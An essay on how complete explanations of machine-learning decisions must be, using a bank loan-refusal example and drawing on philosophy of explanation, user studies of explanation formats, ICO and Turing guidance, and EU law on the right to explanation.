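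Each step depends on the one before it, from data to model to prediction, and Sokol and Flach think the explanations do too. People can't understand an explanation of a model or its predictions if it uses attributes they don't understand. Suppose the loan records include a column called "band C", which the bank bought from a credit agency that won't say how it calculates the figure. A Shapley value could correctly show that band C added 0.08 to the applicant's score, but she still wouldn't know what she had done wrong.

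Sometimes the opacity is harder to notice. Sokol and Flach say that data are "already a model", because they give a partial view of something and carry assumptions, measurement errors and cultural biases. Someone decided how late a payment in the loan records had to be to count as missed, and when to record a borrower as not having repaid. If the bank counted everyone who fell 90 days behind as not having repaid, 0.31 estimates the chance of falling 90 days behind, not the chance that the bank loses its money. The estimate is also based only on people the former loan officers approved. An applicant who doesn't know this could follow every step of the calculation and still misread the result.

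This is a good argument for explaining what the data mean, but a weaker one for explaining the whole training run. An applicant who knows what "missed payment" means and what the score estimates can understand why the bank refused her without knowing the random seed or the order of the training records. Sokol and Flach say only that a comprehensive explanation may need to cover every step, because any step can be opaque. Their argument gives no reason to explain a step that is already clear to the listener.

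Covering more can also confuse people. Sokol and Flach expect people to need several explanations, because each one gives a small and possibly distorted picture of the model, but warn that several can overwhelm people or appear to conflict. For example, a bank might tell the applicant that missed payments did the most to raise her score, and also that she would have got the loan with a higher income. Both can be true, but she may think they conflict. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose choosing explanations in pairs to prevent misreadings, such as inferring something an explanation doesn't convey.

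### Process and outcome

In 2020, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for AI and data science, published *Explaining decisions made with AI*, guidance that covers every stage in a more practical way. The guidance is good practice, not a statutory code. According to a notice on it, it is under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

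The part of the guidance on content, the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, distinguishes two kinds of explanation. An outcome-based explanation clarifies the result of a particular decision. A process-based explanation shows that the organisation followed good practice when it designed and used the system. The guidance also lists six types of explanation and says what the process side and the outcome side of each should contain. For the loan refusal, they would look roughly like this:

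| Type | Process-based content | Outcome-based content |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | How the bank made the system's logic interpretable, from data collection to the final letter | Which inputs and parts of the model mattered most, in everyday language, and how they apply to this applicant |
| Responsibility | Who is accountable at each stage, including outside suppliers | How to ask for a human review, and whom to contact |
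| Data | What data the bank used for training and testing, where they came from, who chose them, and how the bank checked them | Which data about the applicant went into the decision, and their sources |
| Fairness | What the bank did to reduce bias, and the results of its fairness tests | How the system treated similar people |
| Safety and performance | How the bank measures accuracy, reliability, security and robustness | Error rates, the uncertainty of the result, and assurance that the system ran reliably |
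| Impact | How the bank considered and monitors the effects on people and society | What the refusal means for her, and what could lead to a different result |

The explanation "You missed three payments" would fill part of one of these twelve boxes. The process side of the data explanation covers training directly, including how the bank divided its records between training and testing. The ICO doesn't expect every applicant to receive all of this, and advises organisations to choose what to provide based on the decision and the audience.

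The Alan Turing Institute's *Situated Explanations*, a teaching text that uses the same distinction, argues that an account of the outcome is incomplete if it covers only the model's output. In its example, a model classifies surveillance images by whether they show illegal deforestation. Two national bodies receive the same prediction, and one alerts the local authorities while the other does nothing. No account of the image or the network explains why they responded differently. The second body may have a policy of ignoring low-confidence predictions until it knows how the model arrived at the confidence score. It would want to know which experts helped to choose the threshold, why the developers used certain measures of performance, and what they did about low-resolution images.

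Sokol and Flach want to cover every stage so that people understand the system. The ICO says that the main aim is instead to justify a result to the person it affects, which calls for evidence that everyone involved acted responsibly. Such evidence may not identify any cause. If the bank shows that it tested its records for bias and found none, the applicant has a reason to accept her score, but she doesn't know why it is 0.31 and not 0.12. The bank could fill in every box in the process column without knowing why training produced such a heavy penalty for missed payments. Process-based explanation therefore can't replace research like the work that traced induction heads through training.

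Even for justification, people may need less than the guidance suggests. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that people can often judge whether a decision was justified without a complete explanation, by which he means an exhaustive description of the system's inner workings. People usually judge an official's decision by the official's reasons. For example, a judge might give a lenient sentence because she believed the offender was remorseful and she wanted to help him reform. Zerilli thinks a similar account of a machine's decision, in terms of something like beliefs and desires, is often enough if it also tracks how the system behaves. He builds on Dennett's intentional stance and accepts that some cases require a deeper explanation.

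The loan model shows where this might fail. Suppose the old loan officers held some groups of borrowers to harsher standards when recording missed payments. The description "the model aims to avoid bad debts and takes her for a bad risk" could fit the model's behaviour perfectly, but someone who relied on it would never find out that the records were unfair. Finding that out would require the process side of the data explanation.

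### What "complete" means

Zerilli's definition of completeness covers the machinery inside the system. Other writers use the word for much more, or much less.

*Probability, Explanation, and Information* (Railton 1981) describes an ideal explanatory text for each event. For the outcome of a causal process, the text would contain every node and link in the network of causes that led to it, a full description of the mechanisms, and derivations of all the laws involved, at every level of detail. The text for the loan refusal would include the application form, the weights, every step of the training run, the old loans, and the electronics of the bank's servers. The text would be infinitely long if time had no beginning or can be divided forever.

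Railton doesn't suggest that anyone should write such a text. He says scientists want to be able to produce any part of it when they need to, and they divide the work. For example, a chemist may have no interest in where her reagents came from, but a cosmologist may study exactly that. An actual explanation is good to the extent that it provides information about the ideal text. "The Geiger counter is clicking because that rock contains uranium" leaves out radioactive decay and the workings of the counter, but identifies one central feature of the full explanation.

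So on Railton's account, the complete explanation includes every stage, but an explanation that covers only one can still be respectable. He admits that he has no way to measure how much information an explanation gives. Someone who says only that the ideal text has more than a hundred words has also given information about it. Railton accepts this case and places it at the very low end of the scale. But without a measure, his account can't settle whether "she missed three payments" or "the bank trained the model only on people it had approved" better explains the refusal.

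Carl Craver and David Kaplan proposed a narrower standard in 2020, in reply to critics who thought the new mechanists demanded too much detail. They held that details improve an explanation only if they are relevant to the phenomenon, which they specify as a contrast. If the question is why the bank refused the applicant instead of approving her, her missed payments are relevant and the server's brand is not. Craver still keeps the idea of an ideally complete explanation, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he accepts that one would often be very unwieldy and that people have legitimate practical reasons to omit details.

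By this standard, training belongs in some complete explanations and not in others. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says mechanistic explanations answer two kinds of question, and its example of one kind is "How do children develop the capacity for episodic recall?" An account of training answers the equivalent question about a network. This standard is tidier than Railton's view, although in practice it can be hard to decide which details are relevant to a given contrast.

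In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, a 2013 study of users, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues borrowed two terms from logic. Completeness is the extent to which an explanation describes all of the underlying system, or "the whole truth". Soundness is the extent to which each part of the explanation is truthful, or "nothing but the truth". An explanation that correctly lists three of the loan model's ten inputs is sound but incomplete. One that mentions all ten but replaces the network with a few simple rules is more complete but less sound. Sokol and Flach cite this pair but define completeness as how widely someone's understanding applies and soundness as how accurate that understanding is about a particular event, so people who agree that explanations should be complete may want different things.

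### Completeness as leftover information

Wolf, Galanti and Hazan (2019), in *A Formal Approach to Explainability*, define an explanation process mathematically. It involves an input x, the model's output h(x), and an internal state of the model, represented by the activations f(x) in one of its layers. A function g combines the input and the output into an explanation g(x, h(x)). If the model labels a photograph "broccoli", for instance, the explanation might be that the object is green, with a flowering head and a thick stem.

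An explanation is valid if someone could work out the model's output, h(x), from it. Formally, there must be a rule t that turns explanations into outputs with an average error of at most ε₀. When the model gives one of two answers, t must be wrong about h(x) at most a fraction ε₀ of the time.

The explanation is complete if nothing else in the input helps predict the output. Wolf and colleagues make this precise by considering every description of the input, ḡ(x), that shares at most ε bits of information with the explanation. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.) These descriptions are the leftovers. The explanation is complete if anyone who guesses the output from leftovers alone is wrong at least a fraction α of the time. Suppose an explanation mentions missed payments but the model also relies on income, which in this town has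 little to do with missed payments. Income is a leftover that helps predict the decision, so the explanation is incomplete.

Wolf and colleagues prove that a valid explanation is also complete, provided that the model has only two possible outputs and the errors are small. The proof works as follows:

1. The explanation is valid, so the rule t can recover the decision from it with few errors.
2. The leftovers share at most ε bits with the explanation. They can't share more than that with the recovered decision, because applying a rule to an explanation adds no information about the leftovers.
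3. The recovered decision differs from the real one at most a fraction ε₀ of the time. This can add at most 2√ε₀ bits, so the leftovers share at most ε + 2√ε₀ bits with the real decision.
4. If the model approves a fraction p of applicants, the uncertainty in its decision is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. When H(p) is greater than ε + 2√ε₀, the leftovers contain too little information to remove that uncertainty, so guesses based on them must sometimes be wrong.

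The smallest possible error rate α then comes from the equation

(1 − α)H(p) − 2√α = ε + 2√ε₀.

For example, suppose that the bank approves half of its applicants, that someone can recover the decision from the explanation 99 percent of the time, and that the leftovers share 0.05 bits with it. The uncertainty is 1 bit, and the leftovers contain at most 0.05 + 2√0.01 = 0.25 bits about the decision. Solving the equation gives an error rate of at least 10 percent. (The formula printed in the theorem gives 32 percent, but it is the solution for √α and needs squaring.)

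"We have refused your application" is a valid explanation of the refusal, since anyone can work out the decision from it. By the theorem, it is therefore also complete, because anything in the form that has no connection with the decision is useless for predicting it, and so nothing relevant is left over. Wolf and colleagues hope that people will be able to understand the explanations, but say that this can't be formalised. Without this condition, their definition doesn't distinguish an explanation from a repetition of the result.

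An explanation can also be complete in this sense without covering training, because the function g receives only the input and the output. If two banks trained models on completely different records and the models made the same decisions, the same explanations would be complete for both. Wolf and colleagues show how to combine two explanations into a larger one, which they call a union, but a union doesn't cover training either, because both parts still come from the input and the output. For the same reason, their tests of validity and completeness don't examine the internal state.

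Two other definitions cover the internal state. A layer is consistent with an explanation if inputs with similar explanations always produce similar activations in that layer. Conversely, a layer is explainable if inputs with similar activations always get similar explanations.

Consistency carries over to later layers. Suppose that whenever two applicants receive nearly the same explanation, their second-layer activations differ by at most 0.1. If no layer can more than double a difference, their activations differ by at most 0.2 in the third layer, 0.4 in the fourth, and so on up to the output. Explainability carries over to earlier layers instead, because if similar activations in the third layer guarantee similar explanations, then activations in the second layer that are similar enough to produce similar third-layer activations do too.

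An explanation may fit the last layers of a network well and the first ones badly, because a later layer can merge cases that an earlier one kept apart. Guarantees about the output also weaken with depth. If each of 20 layers can double a difference, the bound on that difference grows by a factor of more than a million and becomes too loose to constrain the output much.

### Fuller explanations and their readers

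Kulesza and colleagues ran an early experiment on whether people benefit from more complete explanations. The 17 participants had no background in computer science. Each named five musical artists, and a recommender used the listening habits of about 200,000 users of the site Last.fm to find people with similar and dissimilar tastes. It took the favourite songs of similar listeners as positive examples and those of dissimilar listeners as negative ones, then trained 100 decision trees on them. Each tree was a branching series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness. The recommender combined the trees' votes to choose up to eight new songs the participant might like.

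Participants read the explanations on paper. To vary soundness, the researchers described some of the actual trees, one tree that approximated all 100, or a tree with a single test. To vary completeness, they showed 5, 10 or 15 of the similar listeners, and included or left out the recommender's confidence and a flow chart of the whole process. One group got explanations that were high in both soundness and completeness, one got medium levels of both, and the other two each got explanations that were high in one and low in the other.

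After each song, the researchers asked participants why the recommender had chosen it. They scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10 by subtracting wrong statements from correct ones. They had expected the medium explanations to work best, but most people in that group scored near the bottom. Three of the four highest scores, including the top score of 8.4, came from the group with the most sound and complete explanations. Sound but incomplete explanations led to some of the worst scores. People whose explanations were complete but oversimplified came second on average. They were the most likely to think the effort was worthwhile, but they also gave the three lowest ratings for trust.

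The result has some bearing on training, because the flow chart showed how the recommender had gathered its training examples and learned from them. People seldom used it, but half of those who did described the process correctly afterwards, a higher share than for any other sheet. This gives some support to covering every stage, but each group had only four or five people, and those who got the flow chart also saw more listeners and the confidence figures, so the study cannot show how much the account of training contributed. Although every participant had a full list of the recommender's inputs, every one of them assumed at some point that it used something else, such as the tone of the singer's voice.

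Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, found less support for full explanations. A BDI agent is a program that chooses actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, organised in a tree of goals and plans. In one example, the agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
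- It had its own card.
- A colleague's card was available.
- Ann, whose office has a coffee machine, was out.
- It would rather use its own card than borrow one.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

The answer to "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?" needs only two parts of the full explanation, that the system had its own card and that it preferred to use it. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees and found that the median length of contrastive explanations like this one stopped growing once the full explanations had more than ten parts.

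He then recruited people online and randomly gave them full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. They read about three situations involving a robot that makes pancakes and three involving a search-and-rescue drone. He analysed 104 of the 161 responses, excluding those that failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone among people who read contrastive explanations, and between 3.0 and 3.2 for both among those who read full ones. People who read contrastive explanations were also more confident that the system had acted correctly in two of the six situations. But when all participants compared the two kinds side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two situations, the full one in two, and neither in the other two.

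Surprisingly, neither kind of full explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation, and in two situations people who had read full explanations were less confident in the system than people who had read none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations can put people off.

These results are weaker evidence against fuller explanations than they appear. Winikoff measured trust, confidence and how well people thought they understood, whereas Kulesza and colleagues measured what people actually knew. Winikoff could count higher trust as a success because his imaginary systems deserved it. If a loan model were unfair, an explanation that made applicants more suspicious would help them. His agents also had no training run to describe, so a "full" explanation covered every belief, goal and preference behind one action. Neither study tested the case for covering every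 stage, which would require giving some people an account of training and others the same explanation without it.

### Where to stop

If an explanation has to include the training, it is hard to see why it should stop there, since everything that helped to produce the weights has causes of its own. The former loan officers who decided which borrowers appear in the records followed rules that managers had written, and perhaps many of the borrowers fell behind because a local factory closed. The bank's engineers also had reasons for choosing the objective, the number of layers and the columns in the data.

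According to Sokol and Flach, Gilpin and colleagues proposed that explanations should answer "why" questions until nobody can ask any more. This sets almost no limit, since a determined questioner can always ask another. In Railton's theory the questions do eventually end, because nobody can say why a fundamental law holds, or why a truly random process went one way and not the other. But a bank would have to explain far too much before it reached either point. Even the random starting weights of a training run usually aren't random in Railton's sense, because a computer calculates them from the seed. Railton's practical advice is to fit the amount of information to the situation, since people who could explain everything don't need to show that they can.

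Craver and Kaplan's requirement of relevance excludes many details, such as the brand of the server, but it doesn't stop the regress by itself. If the factory's closure made borrowers repay less reliably, and the model therefore penalised missed payments more, the closure is relevant to the refusal, and so is whatever caused it. The requirement limits how many facts an explanation includes at each step more than how many steps it goes back.

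Under the Alan Turing Institute's proportionality rule, a system with greater impact and scope needs more explanation. A program that decides who can use public services needs far more than one that writes jingles for lifts, which needs almost none. This is sensible advice about how much effort to put into an explanation, but it leaves open which facts to include.

The number of people a model affects is a reason to trace its decisions further back than a person's. In research with citizens' juries that the ICO helped to commission, most members said that where a person would normally explain a decision, the explanation of an AI decision should be similar. This rule would usually leave out training, since a loan officer would mention the missed payments and perhaps the bank's policy, but nobody would expect her to describe her education. However, her education affects only the applicants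 she sees, whereas a single training run affects everyone who applies to the bank, and an error in it could repeat thousands of times.

The best stopping rule for decisions about people seems to be to trace the causes back to choices that someone responsible for the system made and could have made differently. The ICO's guidance suggests this rule without stating it, since its process-based explanations cover only what the organisation and its suppliers did, including who chose the data and how they checked them. For the loan refusal, the rule includes the selection of the records, the objective and the cutoff of 0.20. It leaves out the closure of the factory, although the bank might have to say whether it noticed that its records came from an unusual period.

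This rule suits applicants and regulators because they want to know whom to hold accountable. It would be useless to a researcher who wants to know why networks form induction heads, because nobody decided that they should. Her explanation can stop at what she can change in an experiment, such as the architecture, the data and the random seed.

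## The view that coverage depends on the question

Applicants and researchers need explanations that stop at different points because they ask different questions. Some philosophers generalize from this, holding that no stage of a learned system belongs in every explanation and that the stages an explanation must cover depend on the question. Zednik (2019) developed a detailed version of this view in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, and his main example is also a bank's loan system.

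### Opaque to whom

Zednik starts from a definition by Paul Humphreys, a philosopher who wrote about computer simulations in science. A system is opaque to a person at a certain time if she doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. Zednik takes an element to be something like a step in turning inputs into outputs. An element is epistemically relevant if she could cite it to explain another step or the final output.

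On this definition, no system is opaque in itself. The loan model may be opaque to the applicant but not to an engineer, and an engineer who finds it opaque this month may find it transparent next month. Having the weights doesn't guarantee transparency either. If the network represents heavy debt as a pattern spread over many units, that pattern explains the score better than any single weight.

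The relevant elements can be pieces of hardware, numbers or even reasons. Zednik considers all of these equally real and the explanations that cite them equally legitimate, but not equally useful to everyone. He draws on cognitive science to work out who needs which explanation.

### Four questions about a loan score

David Marr held that a full account of an information-processing system has three levels. One example is a supermarket cash register (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024). At the computational level, the register adds prices. At the algorithmic level, it might use decimal numerals, add the last digits first and carry when the sum exceeds nine. At the implementational level, gears or silicon circuits carry out those steps.

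Zednik gets four questions from these levels, two of them from the first:

- **What** does the system do? The answer is a function f from input states to output states. For the loan model, it gives the score for any combination of entries.
- **Why** does it do that? The answer is a regularity f′ in the world that f follows, such as the tendency of borrowers who miss payments to default later.
- **How** does it do it? The answer describes the intermediate states s₁ to sₙ between input and output.
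- **Where** does it happen? The answer names the physical parts that realize those states.

The second question is narrower than an ordinary "why" because it concerns only what makes the output appropriate, given the environment in which the model learned or now works.

Zednik then takes six roles from a 2018 paper by Tomsett and colleagues and matches them to the questions. In the bank, they would look like this:

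| Role | Person | Question | What an answer might cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The teller who types in the form | What | The format of each entry, and which output to pass on |
| Executor | The employee who acts on the score | Why | The risk that a score of 0.31 indicates |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | Why | The facts about her that counted against her |
| Data-subject | A past borrower | Why | The personal information about him in the training records |
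| Examiner | A regulator | Why | Whether the model links foreign birth with risk |
| Creator | An engineer | How and where | The categories the network has learned, and the hardware |

The assignments are not strict. Engineers also use answers to what-questions, for example to find unnecessary inputs. Zednik also assigns how-questions to examiners in the conclusion. This seems right, because a regulator may need to know whether the network infers someone's origins from other entries. Even where-questions can matter outside engineering. A borrower may want to know which country the bank stores his data in, because laws differ between countries.

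### Looking out instead of in

Zednik concludes that executors, examiners, decision-subjects and data-subjects mostly need to look "out", at the environment in which the system learned its behaviour or now operates, although people usually describe explaining a black box as looking inside it.

He uses an old story, probably untrue, about a network that learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. The friendly tanks had all been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. An officer deciding whether to fire needs to know that the network is responding to the weather. The officer could not learn this from a list of active units unless someone also compared those units with the photographs.

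Layer-wise relevance propagation is one way to find such a fault. It works backwards from the output, using the activations and weights to divide responsibility among the units of each earlier layer, and produces a map of how much each pixel mattered. In the story, the map would probably highlight the sky. Although the method uses the network's internals, its answer is about the photographs. The map helps only if people can recognize what the highlighted pixels show, and Zednik expects networks to often rely on features that nobody can name.

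Answering a why-question takes both evidence of a pattern in the environment and evidence that the model relies on it. The photographs show that weather and allegiance went together, but not that the network relied on the weather. For the applicant, the old records could show that borrowers with three missed payments often defaulted, and an experiment on the inputs could show that missed payments raised her score. She would then know why the model treats her as a risk without needing an account of its individual units.

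This includes the training data but leaves out most of the training run. None of the four questions covers how the network came to penalize missed payments so heavily, which is what the bank's manager wanted to know. Marr's levels describe a system that already works. He and colleagues also recommend Tinbergen's four questions, one of which is how a behaviour develops during an animal's life. Adding that question to the scheme would cover the manager's request.

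### What engineers need from the inside

An engineer who wants to change a model's behavior has to know about the steps between input and output. Zednik imagines that the loan network sorts people into categories resembling character traits, and classes an applicant who once fell for a Ponzi scheme as foolhardy. A bank employee might notice nothing unusual about the applicant. An engineer who wanted to correct the score would need to find that category and see how it affects the output.

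Hupkes and colleagues answered a how-question of this kind in 2018. They studied networks that read sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) from left to right. A network could work out each bracket once it closes, which gives 2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1. Or it could keep a running total and flip the signs inside the brackets, which gives 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1. Both methods give the same answer, but just after reading the 3, a network should be storing −1 if it uses the first method and 6 if it uses the second. The researchers trained a probe to read the stored value from the activations, and the results fitted the running total better. As Zednik notes, this technique only detects information, so it gives an engineer no direct way to change the network's behaviour.

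Researchers disagree about which findings belong to which level. Zednik reserves the implementational level for hardware, but he and his colleagues also include a set of neurons that encodes whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include the multiplications by the weights. One researcher could therefore use a circuit to answer "how" while another uses the same circuit to answer "where". The level assigned to a finding matters less than whether the finding lets someone do what she was trying to do.

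Zednik's view of coverage also differs from that of He and colleagues, who believe that understanding a neural system ultimately requires all three levels, although a single study may deal with just one. But they are writing for scientists who want to understand the whole system, and Zednik can treat that as one more, very demanding question. A narrower question can require less, as when a shopper disputing a bill doesn't have to know how the cash register carries digits.

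Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave open how closely an explanation must match the activations. That also depends on the explanation's purpose. An engineer checking whether the loan network compares debts with income can ignore small mismatches, but the same mismatches could spoil the result if she plans to overwrite the units that make the comparison.

### Purposes instead of roles

A role is only a rough guide to what a person wants to know. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, divide people into developers, operators, validators and subjects, and note that one person can belong to several groups. They match circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders to developers, and counterfactual explanations to the people a decision affects, among others. None of their six kinds of method examines training, so an applicant who suspected that the old records used for training were unfair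 would get an explanation that didn't address that suspicion.

In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) say that a speaker can explain something to an audience to the extent that the speaker can convey information that lets the audience draw the inferences their purpose requires. The purpose comes from the conversation in which someone judges the explanation. In their example, Mo says he understands his fridge, meaning that he can use it to keep food fresh. When it breaks, he says he doesn't understand it, because the purpose is now to repair it.

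An explanation's purpose can differ from what its audience wants. Most refused applicants may only want to know how to get a loan next time, while a consumer group thinks they should be able to contest the refusal. If the two sides disagree about whether the bank's explanation is good, Nyrup and Robinson think they should argue openly about what applicants ought to be able to do. Nyrup and Robinson contrast this with the approach of Zednik, who starts from what people in each role want to know.

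They also use the example of a cheetah, which can run at up to 120 km/h. A biologist can explain this speed by the cheetah's muscles and build, by the fast prey it hunts, or by the history of its species. All three explanations are valid, and each is best for some purpose. They roughly correspond to explaining a network by its internal computation, its environment or its training.

People who use a model may care more about how it was developed than about how it works internally. Nyrup and Robinson describe a hospital tool that Sendak and colleagues built to detect sepsis. Clinicians cared little about what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the treatment did not depend on the cause. They wanted to know what input data the model used, how its developers had validated it, and which decisions it was designed to support.

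A full description of a model can also fail to support the inferences people need. Suppose a program predicts traffic jams at a junction from camera images, using the simple rule that activity in a certain group of pixels makes a jam more likely. If the pixels show a turn-off onto a road leading to the junction, people can predict that roadworks there will upset the program. If they show a car park in another part of the city, the rule describes the program just as simply and accurately, but nobody can predict when it will stop working because they lack the relevant knowledge about traffic. Nyrup and Robinson thus reach Zednik's conclusion by a different argument.

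Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup* (2026) describes how Nyrup and five co-authors revised the framework, drawing on research into AI literacy and treating explanation as a goal-directed activity.

### A comforting falsehood

The main objection to these views is that if the audience decides what counts as a good explanation, a pleasing falsehood could be one. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) distinguishes non-pragmatic theories, in which an explanation is the correct answer to a question whether or not the listener can follow it, from pragmatic theories, in which it is a good answer to give to a particular audience. The paper supports a pragmatic theory for AI because explanations that users can't understand seem pointless, but it notes that such a theory must avoid becoming too subjective.

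Nyrup and Robinson test their own account on a version of the planets example that Kitcher and Salmon used against van Fraassen. An AI system predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma, and his relatives, who believe in astrology, ask why. If the only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about his illness, true or not, then on their account the positions of the stars make a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but reply that the relatives will almost always want an accurate story as well, and that giving them only a coherent one would be paternalistic and possibly manipulative. They add that including truth in the definition wouldn't end the argument with an astrologer, who thinks his theory is true.

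The last point is correct, but it doesn't justify dropping the requirement that an explanation be true. Whoever chooses the purpose may choose a self-serving one. A bank could decide that its refusal letters are meant to keep applicants calm. A letter citing missed payments might do that very well, even if the model had relied on the applicant's postcode instead.

A better reply is that the question determines what an answer should include, but whether the answer is true depends on the facts. The applicant's question makes her missed payments worth mentioning and not the random seed, but whether those payments raised her score doesn't depend on what she asked. The bank can check by changing the number of missed payments and running the model again. On this view, an astrological answer might comfort the relatives, but it wouldn't explain the prediction.

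### True enough

Requiring explanations to be strictly true would rule out many useful ones, since simplified accounts of a model are usually false if taken literally. LIME, for example, represents a complicated network as a weighted sum. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma, in which some explanations match the model but are no use to anyone, while others are easy to read but only loosely connected to what the model did.

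Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, responds by making understanding the goal, because he holds that understanding does not require every statement to be true. He argues that true explanations of a black-box model's decisions are out of reach, partly because training involves randomness and partly because the model may contain millions of interdependent values. This goes too far, because randomness in training doesn't make the finished loan model random, and an engineer can reproduce its arithmetic exactly. His argument about the audience is stronger. A doctor or parole officer who uses a model shouldn't have to become a computer scientist, so she needs a simpler account than the arithmetic.

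Páez borrows the phrase "true enough" from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. A subway map distorts the distances between stations, but it must show the right lines and interchanges. Whether a representation like this is true enough depends on how people will use it.

Páez's standard is still demanding. He criticizes van Fraassen's account of explanation for lacking objectivity, and he wants simplified models to be as faithful as possible, with their limits made completely clear. He also thinks that understanding one decision requires some grasp of the model that made it. Similarly, someone who knows only that greenhouse gases are warming the earth doesn't understand global warming if she can't say what would happen if all human activity stopped. Nor does he think it is enough to observe how outputs change with inputs, because the patterns may not hold when new data differ from the old. So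 an applicant who asks about one score might need to know more about the model than her question suggests.

Without a test for "true enough", almost any simplification could qualify. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, proposes one by comparing two simplifications from science. The ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they never interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions have almost no effect on the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. A simplification in a Dutch government institute's 2021 model of nitrogen pollution was less successful. The model assumed that deposits from roads spread only 5 km while those from farms travelled much further. As a result, it attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later removed the assumption. One theory of idealization, from the philosopher Michael Strevens, explains the contrast by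 holding that a good simplification distorts only things that make no difference to what it explains.

According to Sullivan, the philosopher Will Fleisher has argued that methods such as LIME are idealizations of this kind. They simplify the model, identify the features that made a difference, and focus on one causal pattern among many. Sullivan agrees that this is a reasonable aim but asks whether the methods achieve it. If b is the black-box model and e is the explanation model, one possible rule is that they must agree on every input:

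b(x) = e(x) for all x.

Another rule concerns the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. If X is the full set of features in one case and Y is any group of the supposedly irrelevant ones, then removing Y must leave the decision unchanged:

b(X − Y) = b(X).

The second rule can catch errors that the first misses when nobody tests unusual inputs. For example, it can catch the surrogate that used only income to imitate a model based on postcodes, because changing the postcode would change the model's decision. As with Shapley values, the result may depend on what replaces the removed feature.

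By these rules, LIME and SHAP look doubtful. Sullivan cites a 2019 comparison in which the best method matched the black box about 85 percent of the time and LIME often scored lower. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built classifiers for which LIME and SHAP failed to show the most important feature. Sullivan knew of no experiment that directly tested the second rule, so these results suggest a risk but don't show that every LIME explanation fails. The comparison with the gas law supports simplified explanations in principle, but anyone who relies on one needs to check what it left out.

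### Good advice and the real reason

An explanation can also mislead when everything in it is true. Suppose the model raised the applicant's score mainly because she was born abroad, but would have approved her if she had owed £5,000 less. If the bank tells her to pay off £5,000, the advice is correct and she can act on it, but it hides the main reason for the refusal. Sullivan points out that counterfactual explanations meant as advice generally carry this risk, because they have to leave out anything a person can't change.

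Studying a model and advising an applicant call for different simplifications. To find out how the model responds to income, an engineer can raise the income and hold everything else fixed. Telling the applicant to raise her income would be poor advice if she could only do so by changing jobs, because that would reset her years in her current job, which the model also uses. Sullivan describes the engineer's question as one about how the explanation relates to the model, and the applicant's as one about how the model's inputs relate to the world.

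She accepts advice that omits the main reason for the decision, as long as the bank presents it as advice and not as an account of the decision. An honest explanation must therefore make clear which question it answers and be true in the respects that matter for that question.

### Who can demand what under European law

European law divides the stages among people in a similar way. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Zednik argued in 2019 that this right should cover why-questions but not questions about how a system represents and processes the data. He reasoned that a person owns her data, but the company owns the structures and processes that handle them.

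The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the right on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her finances as too weak. The Court held that she could require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

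This comes close to the reply about truth. The recipient's needs determine the amount of detail, but the explanation must describe the procedure the company actually used, not just a plausible one. The ruling also requires companies to explain somewhat more of the process than Zednik's reading of the GDPR does, though it doesn't entitle the decision-subject to the weights. A company that claims some of the information is a trade secret must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much she may see. An examiner may therefore learn things that the decision-subject doesn't.

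Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concerns the wider decision. It covers people significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. They can ask the organisation using the system for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. For the loan refusal, explaining the score of 0.31 would not be enough, because the cutoff and any human review were also part of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right. The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, so applicants might not be able to rely on Article 86 in December 2026 if a delay is adopted and extends to this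 article.

The Act deals with training separately, in Article 53, which requires providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. One aim is to help copyright holders enforce their rights, so providers must describe the main sources of data but don't have to state what any source contributed to the model's behaviour. A novelist could learn from the summary that a company had trained on a collection containing her books, but not why the model writes as it does.

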